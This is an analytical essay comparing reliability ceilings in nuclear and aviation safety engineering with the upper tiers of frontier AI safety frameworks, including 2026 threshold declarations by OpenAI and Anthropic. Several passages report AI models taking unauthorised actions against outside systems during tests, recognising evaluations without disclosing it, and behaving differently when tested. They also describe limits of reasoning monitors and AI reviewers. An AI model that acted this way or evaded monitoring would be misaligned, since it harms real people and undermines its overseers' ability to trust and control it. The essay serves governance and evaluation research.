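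ONR also expects any system credited with 10⁻⁴ to follow SIL 4 practices. The operator therefore does the work for the highest level but gets credit only for the least demanding figure in the SIL 4 band, a failure probability ten times higher than the lowest that IEC 61508 recognises. The guide gives the same 46,000 tests as the table above for a demonstration at 99% confidence. For plant-wide risk models, which use best estimates, it allows 50% confidence, and about 7,000 tests are enough.

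According to ONR, the protection at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast, had to achieve an overall PFD of 10⁻⁷. That is lower than any single computer system could be credited with, and showing it directly would take 46 million tests without a failure. The designers divided the protection between a primary system, typically credited with 10⁻³, and a secondary system credited with 10⁻⁴. In a parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister confirmed that computers ran the primary system but not the secondary one, and that inspectors would not let the software operate without an acceptable safety case.

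The justification for multiplying the two figures depended on the secondary system being simple hardware. Its directly wired switches had little in common with the primary system's 100,000-line program. The Independent reported that a British Computer Society task force thought it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a program that long. The task force wanted the secondary system upgraded, which would have reduced reliance on the software.

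ONR still regards it as "an open question" whether anyone can show that two computer-based systems are independent enough to multiply their PFDs. If a plant needs a PFD better than 10⁻⁴ and a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material, ONR expects one of the systems to be simple hardware, though an operator may argue for two different computer systems as a special case. ONR also warns against combining many modest claims. When several low-grade computer systems act in the same accident sequence, inspectors should normally allow them a combined PFD of no better than about one in ten.

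Aviation regulators instead kept the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour but certified software without asking for a numerical demonstration that it met this target, because the committee that wrote the certification guidance found no method that gave enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini object that this approach requires a very low failure probability but accepts evidence that can't establish it. *Design for validation*, a paper on digital flight controls, quotes the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority as admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

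### Perfect channels and formal proof

Long testing is not the only possible source of confidence. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed an arrangement in which one channel is complex and the other is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. An assessor doesn't estimate how often the simple channel fails, only the probability that it is imperfect. A perfect channel never fails, so:

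joint PFD ≤ PFD of the complex channel × probability that the simple channel is imperfect

If the complex channel has a PFD of 10⁻⁴ and the assessor is 99% sure that the simple one is perfect, the limit on the system's PFD is 10⁻⁶. This calculation avoids the problem of difficult demands, because whether the simple channel contains a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that the true chance of failure remains unknown, but the architecture determines its form, so the assessor needs only simple arithmetic.

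The assessor's two judgements must still be independent. If both teams worked from a specification with the wrong pressure limit, the assessor could be wrong about both channels for the same reason. The assessor would also need good grounds for being 99% sure that a channel is perfect, which limits the method to very simple channels.

Formal proof is a natural source of such grounds, because it can show that a program meets its specification on every possible input, including those no tester would think of. Littlewood and Strigini point out that proofs can contain mistakes, though they expected better techniques to reduce that risk greatly. Their more basic objection is that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For example, a correct proof that the shutdown closes the valve at 12 bar does not prevent an accident if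 the vessel bursts at 11 bar.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back on their earlier paper and complain that readers had attributed to them a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, which they had not set. They consider it absurd to apply one limit to everything from a few lines of code in a reactor to a national air traffic network. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and the main doubts had moved to whether the test equipment was trustworthy and whether the mechanism that judges each result could detect a wrong one. More failure-free tests will not remove a 1% chance that the equipment can't register failures.

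Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful. He demonstrates that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he accepts that this will not be practical everywhere. He also warns that a team that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. These replies weaken any claim that 10⁻⁵ is an absolute limit, but they don't provide a general way to demonstrate much lower figures for complex software.

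### Whether a SIL measures reliability

The same difficulty affects the levels below the ceiling, because a designer's claim to meet a level's target figure depends on a link between the required practices and failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini call it "astonishing" that users of the standard still did not agree in 2011 on what following a SIL's practices shows about a system's achieved dependability. They accept that stricter practices for more critical software are a reasonable way to get good results, but they complain that there is little hard evidence of how much the practices help.

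A development method's past successes provide only limited evidence that its next system will meet its target. Suppose a method has produced n systems, all of which met their targets, and an assessor started with no opinion about the method. In the model that Littlewood and Strigini use, the assessor should then expect the next system to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, there is still a one in 22 chance that the next system will fall short. The evidence is usually weaker in practice, because nobody can confirm that the earlier systems met a very strict target, and the new system may differ from them in ways that matter.

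They also think the standard ties its practices to the wrong quantity. Careful specification, review and proof are ways of avoiding or removing faults, so they support a belief that the software has none. They provide no direct evidence that software with faults will fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A SIL for software is therefore better understood as a grade of effort than as a measurement. A ceiling on claims stops designers from asserting the most extreme figures, but it adds no support for a SIL 3 figure for software.

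### The same assumptions applied to AI safeguards

For a safeguard on an AI model, a demand might be an attempt to get help with a weapon, and a failure would be an answer that gives real help. If the concern is the model's own conduct, a demand is a task in which the model could do harm. The assumptions behind the formula are harder to satisfy than the required number of tests, because developers can run thousands of such tests in parallel.

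Even when the formula's assumptions hold, a small number of tests can show only limited reliability. In a July 2026 evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, a cybersecurity challenge in 43 separate runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the task in nine runs, a failure rate of about 21%, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. If all 43 runs had been clean, the upper limit on the failure rate at 99% confidence would have been 4.6/43, or about 0.1, which is only the threshold of SIL 1. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that ship with generally released models, so the runs tested the model's behaviour but not the safeguards.

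Attackers undermine the assumption of realistic demands. People who attack a safeguard learn from each refusal and can share whatever works, whereas the gas in a vessel doesn't respond to earlier shutdowns. A filter might block 46,000 representative attempts, which would support a claimed PFD of 10⁻⁴. If somebody then finds a reliable way through and publishes it, most of the next thousand attempts may succeed, even though the filter hasn't changed. Ladkin notes a similar danger in the software with a maintenance mode, since an insider who knew the right combination of inputs could make it fail almost continually. A PFD describes demands that arrive by chance, so when someone is searching for the failure, it is more useful to ask how much effort the search takes.

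Models also change faster than shutdown systems. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that traditional safety work aims at a single deployment decision, whereas frontier models develop rapidly and users can adapt them after release. Strictly, each new version starts with no record of failure-free tests. Carrying over most of the confidence in the previous version, even after a small update, would require a measure of how similar the two versions are in the ways that matter. Littlewood and Strigini could find no such measure in 1993, even for ordinary software.

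Testers also cannot assume that they see every failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Staff discovered a fourth incident when they found transcripts of tests with internet access that the scan had missed. The company then screened about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In its study of models that cheat on tasks, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

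Developers often place several safeguards in sequence, and the arithmetic for two channels also applies to them. McDermid and colleagues suggest considering shared failures when judging how strong such a combination is. One common layer is a second AI model that reviews the first one's actions and reasoning. If the two models come from similar training, they may well miss some of the same problems. If 5% of failures were shared, the second layer could reduce failures by a factor of about 20 at most.

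Mechanical equipment cannot recognise a test, as some AI models can. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose a tester had 46,000 clean runs, found the same in 96% of them, and trusted only the other 1,840. Those runs would support a failure probability of 0.0025, instead of the 0.0001 supported by the full set. Discarding the 96% would be too strict if considering the possibility of a test did not change the model's behaviour, so the tester would need to know whether it did before deciding which runs to count.

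There is evidence of this effect in at least some models. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they strengthened it. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic's reviewers linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

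A model's belief that its situation is simulated can accompany worse behaviour as well as better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when AISI researchers recreated the July incident. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Testers therefore can't assume that awareness of a test makes every result look too good. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains it.

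Testers also can't rely on a model's answers to show that it has recognized a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

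In established safety engineering, final tests are only part of the case for a system's safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, observe that engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions made throughout its development, with tests such as simulated bird strikes as one step among many. They criticise much of the work on safety cases for frontier AI for concentrating on how a finished model behaves in tests. They want the evidence to cover earlier choices too, such as changes to training that limit a model's knowledge of weapons.

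## How frontier frameworks leave their upper tiers open

The IEC can end its scale at SIL 4 because it also tells designers what to do when they need more risk reduction than that. AI developers have found it harder to finish their scales. They can describe abilities that would be very dangerous, but they know much less about which protections would make a model with those abilities acceptable.

The top tier of a framework can lack any of three things. Without a capability threshold, nobody can tell when a model has entered the tier. Without a safeguard standard, nobody can check whether the protections around the model are adequate. Without a stop rule, the company can carry on even if those protections don't exist.

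A framework can specify what happens at a tier even if it has no safeguard standard for it. IEC 61508 has no SIL 5, so a team that needs more than SIL 4 from one system has to change the design. An AI developer could similarly state that it will stop at a certain capability until it knows what protections to require.

The table sorts four companies' frameworks this way: Anthropic's policy at three stages, the latest being *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026); OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025); the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*; and Meta's first *Frontier AI Framework*.

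| Framework | Capability threshold at the top | Safeguard standard at the top | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023) | Left for later | Left for later | Pause until safeguards are ready, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, versions 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | Defined | Named ASL-4, but never clearly defined | Pause, with a wider exception for competitors' conduct |
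| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Defined, mainly by the pace of AI progress | A strong argument for safety, with no fixed list of controls | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Defined in three categories | Not specified | Halt development until it is specified |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Defined separately for each danger | Partly specified | No release without an approved safety case |
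| Meta (February 2025) | Defined by threat scenario | Restricted access and security | Stop development if mitigation fails |

### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It modelled the AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's grades of precaution for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Biosafety levels end at 4, as SILs do, but Anthropic set no highest level for its own scale. It defined ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for the next degree of danger. It left ASL-4 and above for later because it expected that anything it wrote so far ahead would soon be out of date. It promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and to continue in the same way up the scale, so that the level above the one in force would always be defined.

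The second version, in October 2024, made the existing levels less rigid. Anthropic dropped some fixed testing rules, such as using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities and keeping a sixfold margin of scale below each threshold. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic explains in its changelog that the science of evaluation was too immature for anyone to predict confidently how large the margin should be.

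Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March 2025, clarified which abilities would call for more than ASL-3. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up the rate at which AI systems grow more powerful.

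In the same update, Anthropic withdrew its promise, which the changelog describes as a commitment to define the next level's evaluations by the time it developed models at the current level. The company argued that thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so a promise to define them level by level added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This requires a review but no longer sets a point by which Anthropic must define new evaluations. In May 2025, less than two months later, Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3.

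By then Anthropic had thresholds above ASL-3 but not the matching safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, note that the company never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards. The security standard was the clearest part, since Anthropic intended it to prevent states from stealing a model.

Anthropic also adjusted ASL-3 shortly before using it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the potential thieves that ASL-3 security had to protect against. Anthropic had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the main weapons danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. Because Anthropic had already written down the ASL-3 standard,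 outsiders could see what it had removed and judge the reason, which they could not have done for ASL-4.

The stop rule had also changed by this time. Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Williams and Freund point to an exception in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that it was likely to cause a global catastrophe soon. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

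### The 2026 rewrite

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming hard and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it issued its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which no longer included AI R&D-4. Williams and Freund point out that the single research threshold in the new version corresponds to the old AI R&D-5. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have obliged Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to acceptable levels. Anthropic dropped the duty to make that case at that threshold but kept the analysis, having already volunteered to publish a report on sabotage risk for each clearly more capable model.

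In the rewrite, Anthropic also stopped listing controls for future levels, a practice it had found "overly rigid". It still uses ASL labels for the protections on its existing models. For more capable models, it describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. In its view the recommendations are what it would take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and it does not commit to following them alone. This is how the two compare in version 3.4:

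| Ability or use | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new types | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that can withstand state-level theft |
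| Sabotage by AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets | Report on abilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not sabotage anything in a way that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
| Automating, or dramatically speeding up, the work of top research teams | Security research, full logging of critical AI development, alignment assessments, better internal attacks on safeguards, and externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that covers powerful states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the models' own goals |

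Anthropic makes its weakest commitments for the most dangerous capabilities. It expects to keep meeting the industry recommendation for known weapons and for sabotage, but warns that attackers adapt and that models may learn to detect and manipulate tests. It states no such expectation for new types of weapon. For automated research, it broadly expects to lead the industry in good practice, but says that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

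A safety engineer who made the same admission about a shutdown would have to redesign the plant before it could run. Anthropic's policy requires nothing comparable, apart from the conditional delays described below.

Anthropic's plans for automated research are mostly commitments to do certain work, and outsiders can check some of them. In February 2026, for example, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways past a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with bounties run between April and September. The goal covered only the filters against chemical and biological weapons. Reaching it shows that Anthropic has become better at finding weaknesses, but doesn't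 show how many remain.

### A threshold that is hard to define

The automated research threshold is the top tier of Anthropic's policy, and the company has revised its definition twice since February. Version 3.0 referred to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. This is a higher bar, because doubling research effort need not double progress.

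Under version 3.4, a model can cross the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Otherwise, the company has to observe or expect a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI systems by g, a year at double the rate multiplies it by g². Anthropic gives the example of a threefold increase in computing power combined with a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms:

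normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

year at double the rate: 9² = 81

Progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. The second baseline matters when progress would otherwise have slowed. Suppose that a shortage of computing power would have slowed progress from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3, but help from AI brought it back up to 9. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without that help (since 9 = 3²), but no faster than in the past, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed.

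Anthropic defends this result by arguing that a steady trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement. That is reasonable if runaway growth is the only concern. But in this example, half the pace of progress would already depend on work done by AI systems, and those systems could influence how Anthropic trained and tested their successors. The separate sabotage threshold would have to cover that danger. Anthropic concedes that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". According to a company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic decided in November that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build.

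Anthropic has also redefined the threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapon. In version 3.0, it covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, in May, a model has to be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Because the required ability is more specific and the required harm is smaller, it isn't obvious whether a given model is now more or less likely to meet the threshold.

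### When Anthropic would delay

Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment in two situations involving models at the automated research threshold. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections reduce risk at least as much as theirs.

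Neither commitment applies if even one competitor has a comparable model and weak protections. Anthropic rewrote the policy largely with that situation in mind, because it believes that if a careful developer paused, the least careful would set the pace. The commitments also do not apply to a model that crosses only a weapons threshold. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to carry out the plans it makes regardless of what competitors do.

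Since version 3.1, Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause, and that it would strongly consider doing so in other cases. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company used that freedom on 30 November 2026 to suspend the general release of new advanced models. Outsiders cannot predict from the policy when the company will pause again or resume releases.

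Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop or pause AI development, but writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He does not specify in that passage what evidence would convince the company of this. Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

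### From lists of controls to safety arguments

An inspector at the pressure vessel could check a list of controls without much judgement. The list might require two valves of different makes and a monthly test, and the inspector would only have to confirm that the plant has them. A safety argument would start from a claim, such as that a burst is very unlikely, and support it with whatever evidence the operator thinks relevant. Safety arguments suit unfamiliar technology, because an operator can follow a list and still miss a danger that its writers did not foresee. But somebody has to decide how strong the argument must be.

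Anthropic had been moving in this direction since October 2024, when it replaced many specific ASL-3 controls with a description of what the safeguards had to achieve. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applies the newer approach. The section on misaligned models makes eight main claims, some with supporting claims. One main claim is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". This is based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, how the current models were trained, and tests of their behaviour. Another claim is that Anthropic's other protections are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment does exist.

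These two claims work like two layers of protection, and their combined strength depends heavily on what the words mean. Suppose that misalignment which nobody stopped would always lead to a catastrophe. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%:

risk = 0.01 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.004

Another might read them as 5% and 50%, which gives 0.025, about six times as much. Both readings are fair. The industry recommendations have the same problem. They require an argument that harm will not become "significantly more likely", but don't define "significantly" with a number. A 0.01% increase in the risk of a biological attack, an example from Koessler et al., might or might not count. Without a figure, two assessors can accept the same argument and disagree about the risk, although precise figures could convey more confidence than the evidence justifies.

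British nuclear operators also have to argue for their computer-based protection systems, but the regulator, ONR, caps what they may claim and judges the argument. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparisons with the risks from other developers.

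Outside review is mandatory only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The trust can also request it. Reviewers publish their findings but cannot block a decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written by staff of the research organisation with access to extensive non-public data, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

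Anthropic expects such arguments to become harder to trust. It warns that once AI systems carry out much of the research behind a risk assessment, assessors will have to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. The August report already includes Claude's review of the misalignment risk assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it is weak evidence against misalignment because a flaw in the model could affect both the behaviour being assessed and the review.

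### OpenAI's halt until safeguards exist

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two tiers, High and Critical, in three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the High tier if it significantly increases the risk of such harm through existing routes, and the Critical tier if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat.

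The Critical thresholds are fairly concrete. In cybersecurity, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In self-improvement, a model qualifies if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time between model generations to a fifth of its 2024 length and sustains that for several months. Anthropic's corresponding threshold requires only a doubling of progress, so on this measure it would apply much sooner, although the two companies use different baselines.

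OpenAI's framework lists security controls and other protections for the High tier. For the Critical tier, it requires the company in all three categories to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Of the texts compared here, this is the clearest case of a stop rule used in place of specified safeguards.

The weakness of the halt is that, read literally, it ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if nobody has built or tested them. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risks while a Critical model is still in development, which partly addresses this. But OpenAI writes the standard and judges whether it has met it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject, and a board committee provides oversight.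 OpenAI also allows itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it must first acknowledge the change publicly.

Critics noticed the gap immediately. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch judges the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, partly because OpenAI had begun to consider misaligned models used inside the company. But it also calls the framework underspecified and objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. On that view, the framework commits OpenAI to little even where it names safeguards. A copy of the review, posted on another site under the same title, adds that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities.

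OpenAI set no High or Critical tier for its five "research categories", which include models that replicate themselves and resist shutdown, models that undermine their own safeguards, and help with nuclear weapons. It promised further study and various precautions instead. It also removed persuasion from the framework, including the category's top tier, arguing that the danger did not meet its definition of severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds that argument unconvincing, and quotes the old Critical threshold for a model persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy in February 2026, without explanation.

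The halt instruction became relevant in practice within about 16 months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, reported early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had met the threshold.

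### Google DeepMind and Meta

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" separately for each danger, rather than on a single scale, and attaches recommended security levels to some of them. One of the highest capability levels covers a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at comparable cost. For that model, the company recommends roughly the level of security that Anthropic recommends to the industry against theft by states.

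The framework leaves more undefined for misaligned models. Google DeepMind proposes automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a first protection against a model that might undermine human control. This safeguard stops working at the threshold where a model can reason effectively in ways that people cannot monitor, and no replacement exists yet. Such a model may need further protections, which the company treats as a matter for research. The company must approve a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical level. Under the first version of the framework, in May 2024, it could also pause development if a model reached a warning threshold before the protections were ready.

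Meta's framework of February 2025 came closest to setting a ceiling. It started from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, and worked out scenarios that could lead to them. If a model would significantly help someone carry out such a scenario without fully enabling it, the risk was High and Meta would not release the model. If the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, the risk was Critical and Meta would stop development unless it could reduce the risk. Meta would also limit access to a few experts and protect the model against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

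Meta's default response to a Critical model was to stop development, so it could close the tier without inventing safeguards for it. However, the rule applied only if the model would "uniquely" enable an attack. If a competitor's model already made the attack possible, Meta's model might not meet that condition, even if it were just as dangerous. The ceiling could therefore rise whenever a less cautious developer passed it. By contrast, a designer working under the SIL 4 limit can't claim a lower PFD because a neighboring plant has a worse shutdown system.

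### Reasons for leaving the top open, and the replies

Developers' most straightforward reason is that they don't yet know what the upper tiers will require. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold or which protections will then be needed. Its history gives this some support, since it repeatedly had to change its ASL-3 requirements and its research threshold as they became relevant. A detailed ASL-4 list written in 2023 would probably have become outdated. But uncertainty about safeguards explains only why the safeguard standard is missing. OpenAI and Meta were just as uncertain in 2025, and each still committed in writing to stop development.

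Another argument is that if crossing a threshold brings a very burdensome obligation or a pause, a company that judges its own models has a reason not to declare that one has crossed it. Williams and Freund report this as one of Anthropic's justifications for dropping the old commitments. Engineers have a similar reason to assume that accidents are rare, and the IEC responded by restricting that assumption while keeping the obligation at the top level. AI developers could likewise let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, although that body would need deep access to unreleased models.

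Anthropic mainly cites competition, arguing that a developer who stops alone may leave the world no safer. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real but reply that if only collective action can solve it, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. They also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reporting.

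On balance, they came to view the rewrite more favourably than they had at first. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind, though they had already thought a pause unlikely. It could have kept the promise on paper and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate the risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer to a commitment the company would not follow in practice. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models used only inside the company and require Anthropic to explain why it goes ahead.

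That comparison is persuasive about the stop rule, but it doesn't settle whether the safeguard standard should be so general. A company can describe adequate protection, including a figure for acceptable risk, while admitting that it may not achieve it. Anthropic's industry recommendations do this in part, but their test is still a "strong argument". A more precise standard would at least let outsiders say how far a release fell short.

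Williams and Freund also see a disadvantage in losing the pause. Stopping would have given governments and competitors a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect. They also think Anthropic could have made more commitments that did not depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve deployment of any model above a certain level. Anthropic could adopt either without knowing which safeguards its most capable models will need.

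## Two cases in which an upper threshold was reached

Between September and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each declared that it had reached a tier for which it had not fully specified safeguards. OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity, a level for which its framework contained an instruction to halt instead of a list of safeguards. Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated research, for which its policy consisted mostly of promises to do certain work.

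An engineer reviewing the pressure vessel would ask the same four things about both companies: whether anyone had written the safeguard standard before the company reached the threshold, who judged the safeguards sufficient, whether the company reduced the hazard itself or only added protection around it, and what would have made the company stop.

### Astra before its designation

OpenAI first slowed its training because of a different model. During a cybersecurity test, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model involved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models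 and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

Astra took no part in the break-in. Its test results arrived in the first week of August. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI said it was still putting stricter security controls in place and was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them.

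Eleven days later, in its post on pacing development, OpenAI described a wider slowdown and announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and release. Much of the slowdown affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. This is what OpenAI stopped, and when the work resumed:

| Work | What OpenAI did | When it resumed |
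|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or reach the internet | Stopped them right after the Hugging Face break-in | Case by case over the following weeks |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including some Astra training | Paused it for two weeks | Afterwards, on a smaller scale and under stricter controls |
| Internal work with Astra that did not meet the new controls | Paused it from 7 August | As each workload moved to a compliant environment; many had not by 18 August |
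| Large reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra | Held them back for longer | OpenAI restarted a large paused run on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held them back | Still on hold on 1 September |

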